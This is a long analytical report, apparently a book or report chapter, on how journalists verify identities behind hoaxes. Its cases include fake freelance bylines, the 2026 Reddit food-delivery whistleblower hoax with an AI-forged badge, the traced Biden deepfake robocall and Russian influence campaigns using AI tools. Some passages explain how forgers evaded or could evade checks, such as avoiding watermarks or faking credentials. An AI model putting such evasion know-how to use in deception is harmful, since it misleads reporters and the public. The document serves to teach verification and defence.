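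Kaharua told City AM that some clients paid him in cryptocurrency, and that for the others he opened a PayPal account as Joseph Wales, using a fake driving licence bought on the dark web. A payment account that matches a byline is therefore weak proof of identity, but a mismatch is much more useful. In April 2026, an editor at the Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a columnist only when an invoice arrived in another name. He then found that the writer's social media links were dead and the portrait was AI-generated. A mismatch can also be innocent, as with a pen name or a company account, but an honest writer can usually explain it.

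### A stolen name and an unpaid columnist

Editors can search for a new contributor's name to check that the person exists. In September 2026, the magazine Science removed an article whose author had passed this check by impersonating Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism* that Science paid £1,000 and did not notice the impersonation for three months, until it saw the real Williams warning editors online. The magazine's staff and the people quoted in the article had dealt with the impostor only by email. Science had found no factual errors, but two of the quotations had appeared in other writers' stories.

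Searching for Williams would only have helped the impostor, because Williams had a real career. The editors needed to contact her through details they had found themselves, much as reporters could have checked Frelon through the band's Spotify page. Science's managing news editor now wants phone and video calls with writers, though he doubts this system is perfect either. Unlike the invented Blanchard, Williams could also be harmed by the deception. She pointed out that an editor let down by the impostor would understandably turn her away later.

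Payment checks also fail when the writer doesn't want money. Someone writing as "Daniel Robson" placed more than two dozen pieces in Canadian outlets, including three unpaid opinion articles in the Ottawa Citizen. Türkiye Today, which uncovered him, noticed that his work consistently defended the Moroccan state. When the Citizen later asked to meet him, he cited dental surgery and a trip to France, then took offence and broke off contact. The editor of Policy Options had accepted his work partly because other outlets had, and told Tobitt that this was a "trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". Blanchard's early bylines had also served as credentials.

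### Experiment or fraud

There are good reasons to judge Colamedici less harshly than whoever wrote as Blanchard. Blanchard's articles gave readers invented facts, including quotations from untraceable experts on children's mental health services and on the dangers facing journalists in Guatemala. Readers of *Hypnocracy* could judge its argument without knowing who had made it, and a named person eventually gave them an explanation. Purple Magazine has since printed *hypnocracy* (Xun, 2025), an essay under Xun's name, with a note above it explaining who and what he is, which makes the name an open pseudonym.

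But readers did not have that note between January and April 2025. They bought, reviewed and cited the book on the strength of an invented career. Colamedici's praise in the translator's note looked like an independent reader's opinion, although he was praising his own work. Nobody had agreed to take part in an experiment, and telling people afterwards did not give them that choice.

The claim that the deception proved the book's thesis is a poor defence, because any successful hoax proves that hoaxes can succeed. Blanchard's articles exposed the weaknesses of freelance commissioning just as well, and Frelon also called his hoax a test of the media. Anyone can describe a deception as an experiment once it is over, so it matters whether Colamedici had always meant to reveal the truth. A letter left with a lawyer before publication, or a disclosure date in a contract with a foreign publisher,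 would be good evidence that he had. Tlon's account of the project includes no such evidence.

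## The food-delivery whistleblower who did not exist

Frelon, Colamedici and whoever wrote as Blanchard all gave the public a false name. The hoaxer who approached reporters in January 2026 instead asked for anonymity, and so had a respectable reason to refuse most checks. Journalists showed within days that the supporting evidence was forged, but none has publicly identified the forger.

### The post and its reach

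On 2 January 2026, a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a 586-word confession. The poster claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a large food-delivery company, which the post did not name, and to be drunk, angry and using a burner laptop at a public library. *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim* (Pringle, 2026) describes the allegations. The post alleged that product managers met every week to discuss how to squeeze more out of the drivers, whom they called "human assets". It also alleged that an algorithm gave drivers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from anyone who readily accepted bad ones, and that the company delayed ordinary orders by five to ten minutes so that "priority" orders would look fast.

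The post received over 87,000 upvotes and about 5,000 comments, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026). A screenshot on X reached 36.8 million impressions, according to Gülen (2026), *Viral Reddit whistleblower exposed as AI hoax*. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, replied on 3 January that the post was not about his company. Andrew Macdonald of Uber wrote that he suspected someone had made it all up, and Grubhub also issued a denial. These responses didn't settle much, since a guilty company would have denied it too.

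Jones (2026) notes in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets had meanwhile lent the allegations credibility. The Verge, which later helped expose the hoax, had asked readers in a short item which company they thought the post was about. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* points out that the question was still in the item after the exposure.

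### Newton's checks, in order

Casey Newton of Platformer messaged the Reddit account with his contact details on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Nine minutes later, someone wrote to him on Signal and mentioned the Reddit message. This was good evidence that the source controlled the Reddit account, because an outsider would not have known about the message. Frelon could never offer reporters the same proof for the Velvet Sundown. But Newton's evidence connected the source only to the Reddit post, not to any delivery company.

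**Writing style.** Newton promised the source anonymity but said he needed to verify who he was talking to. The source offered a badge with the name hidden and complained that other news organisations "required far more personal informatin than I am willing to risk". Newton noticed that the messages were full of spelling and usage mistakes, while the post had been clean. Reddit users saw the same contrast between the post and the account's replies to comments. The contrast suggested that the person chatting had not written the post unaided, but an honest leaker might also have had help. One commenter on Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* suggested that someone afraid of being traced might use AI to disguise their style. The mismatch was therefore only a reason to keep checking.

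The next morning, the source sent the 18-page paper, titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It purported to come from Uber's "Marketplace Dynamics Group", was dated 14 October 2024 and had "Confidential" across every page. Newton admits that it fooled him at first. Most of it described the software behind the desperation score, but it also supported every other claim in the post, however unrelated. Although it was presented as a paper on system architecture, it had a long section on evading regulators, which mentioned Greyball, a tool Uber really had used to hide from them. It also proposed using drivers' Apple Watches and phone microphones to detect distress, so that the company could offer distressed drivers less.

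The paper's contents were so convenient that they should have worried a reader, but Newton lacked the technical knowledge to fault the paper himself. The former ridesharing engineer he consulted explained that companies write up their experiments in narrowly focused documents and do not put sinister plans in writing. Companies do sometimes write down things they later regret, so the paper's format was probably the better clue.

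**Colleagues.** The source then pressured Newton, telling him that other reporters had the paper and asking when he would publish. Newton asked whether any current or former colleague could help him understand it. "Not really," the source replied. This was the first request that software could not easily satisfy, because Newton could have checked a colleague's history separately. A frightened employee might have given the same answer, but it increased Newton's doubts, and he examined the badge again.

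Casey Newton uploaded the picture of the badge to Gemini, which can detect SynthID watermarks. The result indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. No other check gave such clear evidence against it, although a real employee could have used Google's software to hide a name on a real badge and got the same result. Uber ruled out that explanation when it told The Verge that Uber Eats badges do not exist. Former Uber employees agreed, according to TBPN Digest's *Casey Newton debunks viral Reddit hoax accusing Uber and DoorDash* (2026), a summary of an interview with Newton.

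Newton told the source that he would need a name and a LinkedIn profile to continue. The source replied, "Thats ok. Bye," and deleted the Signal account a few hours later. The refusal alone would have proved little, because people with real secrets also walk away when reporters ask who they are. But coming after the forged badge, it left Newton with no evidence worth pursuing and no one to ask for more.

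### What other reporters added

The Verge ran the post's text through eight detectors and chatbots. Five rated it as likely AI-generated, two rated it as human, and ChatGPT gave no definite answer, according to the results quoted on Slashdot. This split shows at most that the text was probably AI-generated, and honest sources use AI too. In The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI*, the whistleblower lawyer Dave Jochnowitz reports that a growing number of clients use AI to compose everything, including their first emails to him.

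The source also sent The Verge an image of an Uber Eats badge, with black boxes apparently covering a name and photograph. Gemini again attributed the image to Google AI. It also pointed to misaligned words, distorted colour along the border and the odd choice of an Uber Eats logo for an engineer. These observations were a chatbot's opinions and much weaker evidence than a watermark, though Uber could confirm or deny the detail about the logo.

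Alex Schultz of Hard Reset had also exchanged Signal messages with the source. In the passage Pixel Envy quotes, he reports that the source was circulating the fake document among journalists, hoping one would publish it, and concludes that the aim was to defame Uber Eats. The forged evidence does all point to Uber. But the original post named no company, and the hoaxer may have chosen Uber only when reporters asked for a badge, which needed a logo.

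According to TBPN Digest, an NBC News reporter told Newton that the hoaxer had used Nano Banana, a Google image tool, to turn her own genuine employee badge into the Uber Eats one. This account is second-hand, but it fits Gemini's finding and would explain why the badge looked plausible. Her original could also connect the badge's maker to the claimant, whereas the SynthID watermark connected the badge only to Google's software. If she sent the picture to the claimant in their correspondence and gave it to nobody else, the claimant either forged the badge or was working with the forger.

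### What remains unproved

The reporters established that someone had made or edited the badge with Google AI and that the supporting evidence was false. Newton believes AI also produced the 18-page paper. This is likely, but no watermark or record confirms it.

Some of the post's claims could be true even though its evidence was forged. Harry Campbell, who founded a website about gig driving, disputed the claim that the priority fee buys nothing. He told Restaurant Business, in *A dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes a nerve*, that customers who pay for priority get their food first when a driver is carrying several orders. Newton noticed that the post also contradicted itself on this point. It called the fee a psychological trick that bought nothing, then said that the company slowed down everyone else's orders, in which case the fee did buy something. The companies have denied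 the remaining claims, and no credible evidence supports those claims. That is enough to disregard the post, but it does not prove that no delivery company has ever scored its drivers this way.

Nobody has shown who the hoaxer was, whether they acted alone, or whether they had worked in the industry. The motive is also uncertain. Newton thought the most likely culprit was a bored teenager, but wondered whether someone had been trading the companies' shares or betting on prediction markets. Alexios Mantzarlis guessed that it was a prank, but told Platformer that Russian influence operations also use false leads to waste reporters' time.

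Different records could help decide between these theories. Unusual bets placed just before the post would suggest a financial motive, and Google or Reddit may hold account records that lead to a person. Newton had none of these records and knew only which company's software had made the badge.

### If the badge had carried no watermark

If the hoaxer had used an image generator that adds no watermark, Gemini would have found nothing, and Newton would have had a plausible badge and a paper he couldn't fault on his own.

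He probably still would not have published. He writes that no good reporter would run a story based on one document and an unknown source, and this source had already failed to produce a colleague. The engineer would have found the same mistakes in the paper, and Uber would still have said the badge was not its own.

Without the watermark, though, the public might well have kept believing the hoax. The simplest evidence against the badge would have been the statement from Uber, the company it implicated, and many readers would have expected Uber to lie. Even with the watermark result to hand, one Slashdot commenter mocked Uber for dismissing as AI fiction the practices that people constantly complain about. Gemini's finding did not depend on Uber's honesty, and anyone with the original image could repeat the test.

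A more careful forger could also have put the right logo on the badge and written two dull pages about a single experiment. Newton published the whole document and described its flaws, which helps other reporters but also shows the next hoaxer what to fix. A colleague with an independent work history would be much harder to fake.

### Why the claims rang true

Delivery companies had earned much of the suspicion. DoorDash had agreed to pay $16.75 million to settle a New York State lawsuit accusing it of using customers' tips to cover part of drivers' guaranteed pay. Restaurant Dive reports that the company did not admit the findings and had settled a similar case in Illinois for $11.3 million. About a week after the hoax was exposed, New York City's consumer and worker protection department, DCWP (2026), reported that changes to the Uber Eats and DoorDash apps had made tipping harder and reduced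 couriers' tips by more than $550 million. Los Deliveristas Unidos, which represents the city's couriers, told Restaurant Business that the post's claims "fit a pattern delivery workers know all too well". Drivers cannot see the algorithms that set their pay, so they could not easily refute a story about a secret score.

Readers had reason to think that such companies might behave badly again, and a bad reputation also attracts forgers, who need a story that people are ready to believe. The lawsuits and the Greyball affair were public, so anyone could have worked them into a post or a technical paper. The overlap with known misconduct therefore did little to show that the author had inside knowledge, just as Frelon's correct statement about Suno did not show that he belonged to the band.

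Pixel Envy argues that the industry's record called for more scepticism, because a false story confuses people about the documented abuses. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* argues that the post harmed almost nobody and that the real problem is that it sounded true. Pixel Envy has the better argument, because the next courier with a genuine complaint about pay will have to persuade people who remember being fooled, and the companies can now cite a notorious fake.

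### The position of real sources

Real whistleblowers do many of the things that made this source suspicious. They may refuse to involve colleagues, hide the name on a badge, ask AI to rewrite their words or disappear when a reporter presses them. If reporters treat any one of these as proof of a hoax, they will turn away honest sources. Newton's case against the source was strong because the badge was forged, the paper was wrong in ways an insider could explain, and the source could offer nothing else.

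The stakes are growing because more people are leaking anonymously. *Anonymous Sources*, AIWI's collection of whistleblower cases from the AI industry, tracks 30 selected anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases its compilers had documented in nearly a decade. It attributes the anonymity to fear of retaliation.

A source can be anonymous to the public but known to the reporter, which is the arrangement Newton sought when he asked for a name. This arrangement is sound, but the source bears most of the risk. Technology offers limited help so far. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, concludes that current tools are better at checking content than at checking whether the person presenting it is who they claim to be. Participants observed that a reporter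 often cannot reliably confirm even that a human is on the other end of a call.

Sources have the same difficulty with reporters. ICIJ's *Phony whistleblowers, fake journalists and cyber spies* (2026) describes how people posing as reporters from ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, asked Taiwanese officials and human rights advocates for sensitive data. So an employee with a real badge has good reason to hesitate before sending it to a stranger who claims to be a journalist. A photo of a press card should not reassure them much, since the hoaxer apparently needed only an image editor to turn an NBC badge into an Uber one.

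## The Biden robocall: a chain of responsibility that was traced

Nobody has publicly identified the food-delivery hoaxer or the person behind Margaux Blanchard. In an earlier case, the public learned in about five weeks who had written a fake message, who had made the audio and who had sent it out. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a company placed 9,581 automated calls to likely Democratic voters. A voice like President Joe Biden's told them, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Biden had not recorded the message, and voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

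The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, is the fullest account of the case. The calls displayed the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was treasurer of a group urging voters to write in Biden's name because it was not on the ballot. The calls were layered impersonation with a false flag, because the number made the message look like the work of Biden's local supporters and directed the blame at someone who had nothing to do with it.

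### From the complaint to the client

The investigation began because of the false number. At about 6.17 that evening, a man rang the former chair about a political call he had just received, and ten more calls followed by eight o'clock. One woman said that Biden had phoned her and that she wanted to be taken off the list, because the recording gave the same number for that purpose. The former chair reported the calls to the state attorney general's office on Monday morning, and the White House confirmed that day that the recording was fake, so voters who followed the news could learn this before the primary. The complaint showed whose number the caller had used, but gave no clue to the caller's identity.

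Investigators then turned to call tracing. A telephone call often passes through several companies, and each knows which company or customer handed it over. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium run by the trade association USTelecom, follows these handovers back towards the caller. A false caller ID does not prevent this, because each company still has to know whom to bill.

The trace led to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier to handle many of the calls. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, which plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. Life also identified Voice Broadcasting's client as Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans. The FCC cites Life's 7 February reply to a subpoena for this identification, so investigators had Kramer's name 17 days after the calls and more than two weeks before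 the public did.

The state attorney general was pursuing the same companies. On 6 February, the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) ordered Life to stop violating the state's election laws, and announced subpoenas and document preservation notices for Life, Lingo and others. Such notices are useful early in an investigation, before anyone has a chance to alter or destroy records.

Life's records included Kramer's emails to Voice Broadcasting. On the Friday before the primary, he asked for a Sunday night robocall to about 25,000 numbers. Over the weekend he sent a list of voters, the recording, the number to display and a start time of 6.15 p.m. These emails are strong evidence that Kramer was the publisher and that he chose the false number. They could not show who had made the attached recording. The call trace could not show that the voice was synthetic, since a carrier would have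 handled a real message from Biden in the same way.

### The magician's records

Pindrop, a company that analyses voices to detect fraud, examined the audio and concluded that text-to-speech software from ElevenLabs had generated it. The analysis did not identify the customer who had used the software.

The customer came forward himself. On 23 February, NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) identified him as Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, who said Kramer had hired him to imitate Biden with AI. Carpenter told NBC that he had used ElevenLabs, which matched Pindrop's analysis, but an impostor could have said the same because that analysis was already public.

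Carpenter's records were much better evidence. He showed reporters text messages, call logs and Venmo payments. According to Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024), the records included a text from Kramer about an emailed script and a $150 payment from an account in the name of Kramer's father. Someone could have forged the screenshots, and the payment was not in Kramer's own name.

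Investigators later settled both doubts. Kramer's emails, which he gave the FCC under subpoena, show that he sent Carpenter the script at 8.57 a.m. on 20 January and received two versions of the recording at 10.13. Kramer also explained that his father kept track of payments to campaign workers who had no bank accounts. Kramer's records matched Carpenter's, although the two men were by then at odds.

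The records could not show what Carpenter knew. He said he had thought that Kramer worked for Biden and that the recording would save the candidate a trip to a studio. Kramer agreed that Carpenter did not know how the recording would be used, and Kramer had little reason to protect the man who had exposed him. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," Carpenter told the Associated Press (Fortune, 2024). The comparison fits the difference between making a recording and publishing it, but how far it excuses him depends on whether he really believed Biden's campaign had ordered the recording.

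### Kramer's confession and his motive

Kramer publicly accepted responsibility on 26 February and spoke to federal and state investigators three days later. Unlike Frelon's claims to have made the Velvet Sundown or written as Blanchard, Kramer's confession matched records that other people had held since before the calls. He also gave details missing from those records, saying he had written the script himself, had included Biden's favourite word "malarkey" to catch people's attention, and had found the former party chair's number in a public campaign-finance filing.

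His stated motive is harder to check. Kramer said he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI in politics, and compared himself to someone who slips through airport security to expose its flaws. He told reporters he had meant to stay quiet until after the South Carolina primary in late February, but that Carpenter had gone to NBC first.

Some of the evidence fits this account. Kramer told investigators that he had picked the former chair partly for their media contacts, which someone hoping to escape notice would be unlikely to do. But the morning after the calls, he sent Carpenter a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh". Carpenter stated that Kramer had told him the call could not be traced because the number was false. He also stated that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails, which someone planning to go public in a month would have had more reason to keep.

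Kramer had also done paid work for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden in the primary. Kramer said that this work was under a separate contract to get Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, and that the campaign knew nothing about the calls. The FCC recorded his statement that he had not acted for anyone else, and the published evidence does not contradict it. The call trace, the emails and the $150 payment all lead to Kramer, but they cannot rule out a conversation that left no record.

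### Why carriers could trace the calls

Carriers keep records of calls partly for billing, but tracing also depends on law. Federal rules require American carriers to answer traceback requests, and the FCC can penalise those that break its rules. It can also let other carriers refuse a company's traffic, which is a more serious threat because a telephone company cannot survive for long if no other company will connect its calls. On 6 February 2024, the FCC told other carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic unless Lingo dealt with illegal robocalls within 48 hours.

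Since June 2021, carriers have also had to sign the caller ID on calls that travel over internet-based networks, using a system known as STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) explains how it works. The first carrier attaches a cryptographically signed statement to the call, with one of three grades:

- **A:** the carrier knows its customer and has verified that the customer is entitled to use the number.
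- **B:** the carrier knows its customer but has not verified the number.
- **C:** the carrier has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad.

The carrier at the other end can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious.

Lingo gave an A-level attestation to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls. According to the FCC's *Order* (2024), which settled the case against the company, Lingo relied on earlier background checks on Life, 16 years of Life's calling patterns, and Life's promise to verify its own customers' numbers. Lingo did not check the number itself. The calls therefore carried genuine signatures on a false statement, which made the spoofed number look more trustworthy even though the system was designed to expose such numbers.

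A signature at least identifies the company that vouched for the call. The FCC describes signed caller ID as a digital identifier that helps with tracing, and Lingo could not easily deny having signed the call. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Lingo must now obtain independent records of each customer's identity, and may give a call an A-level attestation only when Lingo itself supplied the number.

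Kramer was easy to trace, however, because he hired American companies that knew him and sent them written instructions. If he had paid a foreign calling service under a false name, the trace might have ended at the company that brought the calls into the United States, or at the false name.

### Five legal outcomes

When the FCC fined Kramer, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned anyone planning similar calls that "we will find you and you will pay", but finding Kramer proved easier than getting him to pay.

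| Case | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FCC, false caller ID | Kramer | $6 million fine in September 2024, which he refuses to pay |
| FCC, incorrect signatures | Lingo | $1 million settlement in August 2024 |
| State criminal trial | Kramer | Acquittal on all charges in June 2025 |
| Federal civil suit | Life and Voice Broadcasting | Settlement approved by the court in May 2025 |
| Federal civil suit | Kramer | Order in November 2025 to pay three voters $7,500 each, which he also refuses to pay |

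The FCC fined Kramer for making the calls appear to come from someone else's number, not for the cloned voice. Federal law forbids anyone to display misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the call is about. The FCC verified a sample of 3,000 calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled it because the conduct was so serious. Kramer never contested the proposed fine.

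### How a jury acquitted a man who had confessed

The New Hampshire Department of Justice originally charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, based on 13 people who had received the call. At his trial in Belknap County in June 2025, he admitted arranging it. The jury still acquitted him on all charges, Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

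Kramer's confession established that he was behind the calls. To convict him, the jury also had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that his actions met every part of the definition of a crime. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional place in the calendar, but the state held its primary anyway. Kramer argued that this made the vote a meaningless straw poll, so the law against voter suppression did not apply (Insurance Journal, 2025). Biden's absence from the ballot may also have complicated the charge of impersonating a candidate.

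The party eventually seated the state's delegates at its convention, which was a good answer to the straw-poll argument. But criminal juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show which argument worked, or that someone else sent the calls. A news report would be wrong to say either that Kramer was cleared of making the robocall or that he was guilty of voter suppression.

The civil case used different laws and a lower standard of proof, under which the plaintiffs had only to show that their claims were more likely true than not. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) notes that an acquittal does not prevent such a claim. The League of Women Voters and three voters sued under federal voting and telephone laws and two state laws on political calls. All three voters had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway, but the voting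 law also covers attempts to intimidate or coerce. The court awarded each voter $2,500 in damages set by the telephone and state laws, and tripled the sum because Kramer had acted knowingly. It also banned him from running similar calls nationwide.

The League of Women Voters called the judgment a critical precedent, but it is probably a weak one. Kramer never appeared, so the court heard no opposing argument and treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens could sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. Of the three cases against him, Kramer won only the one he contested. Given his admissions, this casts little doubt on who arranged the calls, but it leaves open how a contested civil case would have ended.

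In December 2025, Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the voters, because a jury had acquitted him. His refusal to pay the FCC has a better legal basis. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about mobile carriers that FCC fines are not binding until the Justice Department wins a jury trial, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The FCC's findings would carry no weight at that trial. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, and Kramer's fine falls under the same procedure, so the government has until September 2029. There are no known reports of such a suit or of any payment by Kramer.

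### Why social media posts are different

If someone had posted the fake Biden recording on social media, no American law would have required the platforms to trace it to its source. Disclosure rules for AI companies and platforms mostly concern labels. Investigators can demand the records of a particular account, as they did in the ChatGPT case, which may lead them to a person. But if a user downloads a clip from one service and uploads it to another, the second may have no record of its origin. A telephone call avoids this problem because each carrier receives it directly from the previous one.

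To close the gap, platforms would have to record who copied what from whom, or verify the identity of everyone who posts. Private messaging services would need a way to recognise a forwarded clip, which is hard to do when encryption keeps the company from reading messages.

The privacy objection to such a duty is that it would collect information about everybody to catch a few people. Whistleblowers, dissidents and people leaving violent partners have good reasons to post anonymously. A database built to find people like Kramer could also help a government find its critics, or help anyone who stole it find almost anyone. American law also gives some protection to anonymous political speech. In 1995, the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

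Telephone tracing also raises privacy concerns, but it intrudes less. It normally starts with a suspicious call and follows that call's route, and the carriers do not need to know what anyone said. New Hampshire also requires recorded political calls to name the organisation behind them and whoever is paying, so Kramer had no right to anonymity. Someone posting a political video from a personal account has a stronger claim to it.

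A narrower duty would be easier to defend. Courts could order platforms to preserve the records of specific accounts soon after a suspected election fake appears, much as New Hampshire did with the telephone companies. Investigators still couldn't trace a clip to its source whenever someone had copied it from elsewhere, but nobody would have to monitor every user.

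## Fake news reports, baited fact-checkers and a front research centre

Kramer sent one recording to one calling company, whose records led investigators back to him. The people behind a foreign influence operation, by contrast, may publish hundreds of fakes over several years, through accounts they expect to lose.

Since at least September 2023, the operators of Matryoshka, a Russian campaign also known as Operation Overload, have fabricated news reports and then asked journalists to check them. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a different sort of Russian operation, whose operators ran a research centre in Latin America. The centre's employees apparently did not know who they were working for.

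### How the bait works

The news agency AFP and antibot4navalny, an anonymous volunteer group that tracks Russian influence campaigns, described the campaign in January 2024 and named it after Russian nesting dolls. According to Recorded Future (2024), they had found "dozens or even hundreds" of fake accounts sending false leads to French organisations. The Finnish software company CheckFirst gave the campaign its other name in June 2024.

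The operators start with a fabricated item, such as a video with a real outlet's logo, a photograph of graffiti or a screenshot. They spread it on Telegram, X and websites they control. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024) calls this "content amalgamation". Someone who searches for the story finds it in several places and may mistake the copies for independent evidence of a real event.

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found accounts posting the fakes in replies to news organisations, fact-checkers and public figures from more than 60 countries. The operators also wrote to their targets directly, on X and by email, asking them to investigate. In some emails, the senders posed as concerned citizens who had seen a dubious claim in Russian media, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Pro-Russian actors flooding newsrooms with fake content to overwhelm fact-checkers*.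 They asked journalists to verify the claim and share the findings widely.

The operators therefore hide behind two false identities. The logo attributes the video to a publisher that had nothing to do with it, and the email appears to come from someone who distrusts the video. Frelon needed reporters to believe him, but the concerned citizen does not need anyone to believe the video, because the operators want fact-checkers to doubt it and set out to disprove it.

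According to CheckFirst, the requests are meant to take up fact-checkers' time and to prompt published debunks, which can carry the claim to people who would never have seen it on Telegram. Sending a request takes the operators very little effort, so it matters little to them if most are ignored. The New Arab found two cases in which the campaign disrupted the work of fact-checking outlets.

A newsroom can usually expose the false logo quickly by checking the real outlet's website or asking its editors, which is more reliable than using an AI detector. Checking a photograph of graffiti can take much longer, because there is no publisher to ask and someone may have to find the wall.

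The operators also impersonate the people who investigate them. In June 2026, Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat told CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, that the operators had again put Bellingcat's name and logo on a completely false claim. UNITED24 Media reported that one of the fake videos in an earlier campaign against Moldova's president purported to come from VIGINUM.

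### How the campaign grew

CheckFirst compiled its first report with Reset Tech, a London nonprofit that tracks disinformation, and more than 20 fact-checking organisations that passed on what they had received. By June 2024 the operators had targeted over 800 organisations with around 2,400 tweets and more than 200 emails. Most of the links in these messages led to Telegram.

That September, CheckFirst reported that the operators had turned to the American presidential election. One message, on 4 September, said Kamala Harris had a low IQ. Russian-language Telegram channels had begun distributing fake TikTok videos, and the campaign was using AI-generated content.

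The operators then came to rely mainly on AI. In its third report, published in June 2025, CheckFirst counted over 700 emails and nearly 600 different fakes since September 2024. The outlets now included Bluesky and TikTok. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* puts the figure at 587 items in eight months, or more than two a day. The researchers said the operators had made most of them with AI, largely using free online consumer tools. These tools let them produce several versions of one story in several languages, as content amalgamation requires.

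The number of recorded emails more than tripled between the first report and the third. CheckFirst can count only the emails that recipients pass on, so some of this increase may come from recipients passing on a larger share of them.

The operation's audience did not grow in step with its output. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) studied posts from early 2025 and called the operation's influence "underwhelming". Its sample was 135 items aimed at ten countries, chiefly Germany, France and Ukraine, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-aligned operation manipulates audio and images to impersonate experts*. ISD left out Telegram, where the posts often seem to be meant for Russian speakers, so its assessment covers the campaign's effect abroad. The fakes may have had more influence in Russia, where a video with a Western logo could persuade people that even Western journalists have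 turned against Ukraine.

Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* reports a similar pattern in other AI-enabled operations. Some of them rely on mass-produced, provocative material that attracts minimal visible engagement.

The campaign has continued through 2026. Fiorella described a series of vertical videos attacking President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, which often appeared on Russian-language Telegram channels before English versions reached X. From June, the operators also targeted the September elections in Germany. Meyer (2026), in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, lists the state elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Berlin, and the local elections in Lower Saxony. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian fakes using the names of trusted media rose by 850 per cent in a year. This figure also measures output, not how many people saw or believed the fakes.

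### The Social Research Center

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to two covert operations, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian operation Dark Clark, after an invented woman named Mia Clark.

Clark apparently ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operators used this name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research.

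The people involved had very different degrees of responsibility:

- **The operators** wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. OpenAI does not allow access from there, so they used VPNs, which hide a user's location. They reported to superiors whom OpenAI has not identified.
- **The intermediaries** passed the operators' instructions or stories on to others. Mia Clark was an invented one. News outlets can also be intermediaries, and their editors may be fooled, sympathetic or paid.
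- **The unwitting participants** included the centre's employees. OpenAI concluded that they did their research in good faith and "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation", as Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports.

The centre's staff would have passed most of the checks that exposed Margaux Blanchard. An editor who rang one of them would have reached a real researcher with a real name, who could truthfully say who had done the work. An AI classifier would have been right to rate much of the writing as human, but that would not have exposed the deception, which was about who was paying and giving orders. The researchers themselves seem to have been wrong about that.

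OpenAI had exposed a cruder front in August. The International Burke Institute claimed to be based in Israel and listed famous thinkers such as Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles investigators checked were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The institute also listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never heard of it. Emailing a listed expert would have cast serious doubt on the institute, whereas emailing the Social Research Center would have brought reassurance.

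It is not obvious what the operators gained from honest articles about the Indian diaspora. OpenAI suggested that the Burke Institute's operators were building assets they could scale up later, and a respectable centre with real employees would suit that purpose even better.

### Forged leaks and a real school event

Dark Clark's operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the false claims prompted fact-checks and official denials. However, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors.

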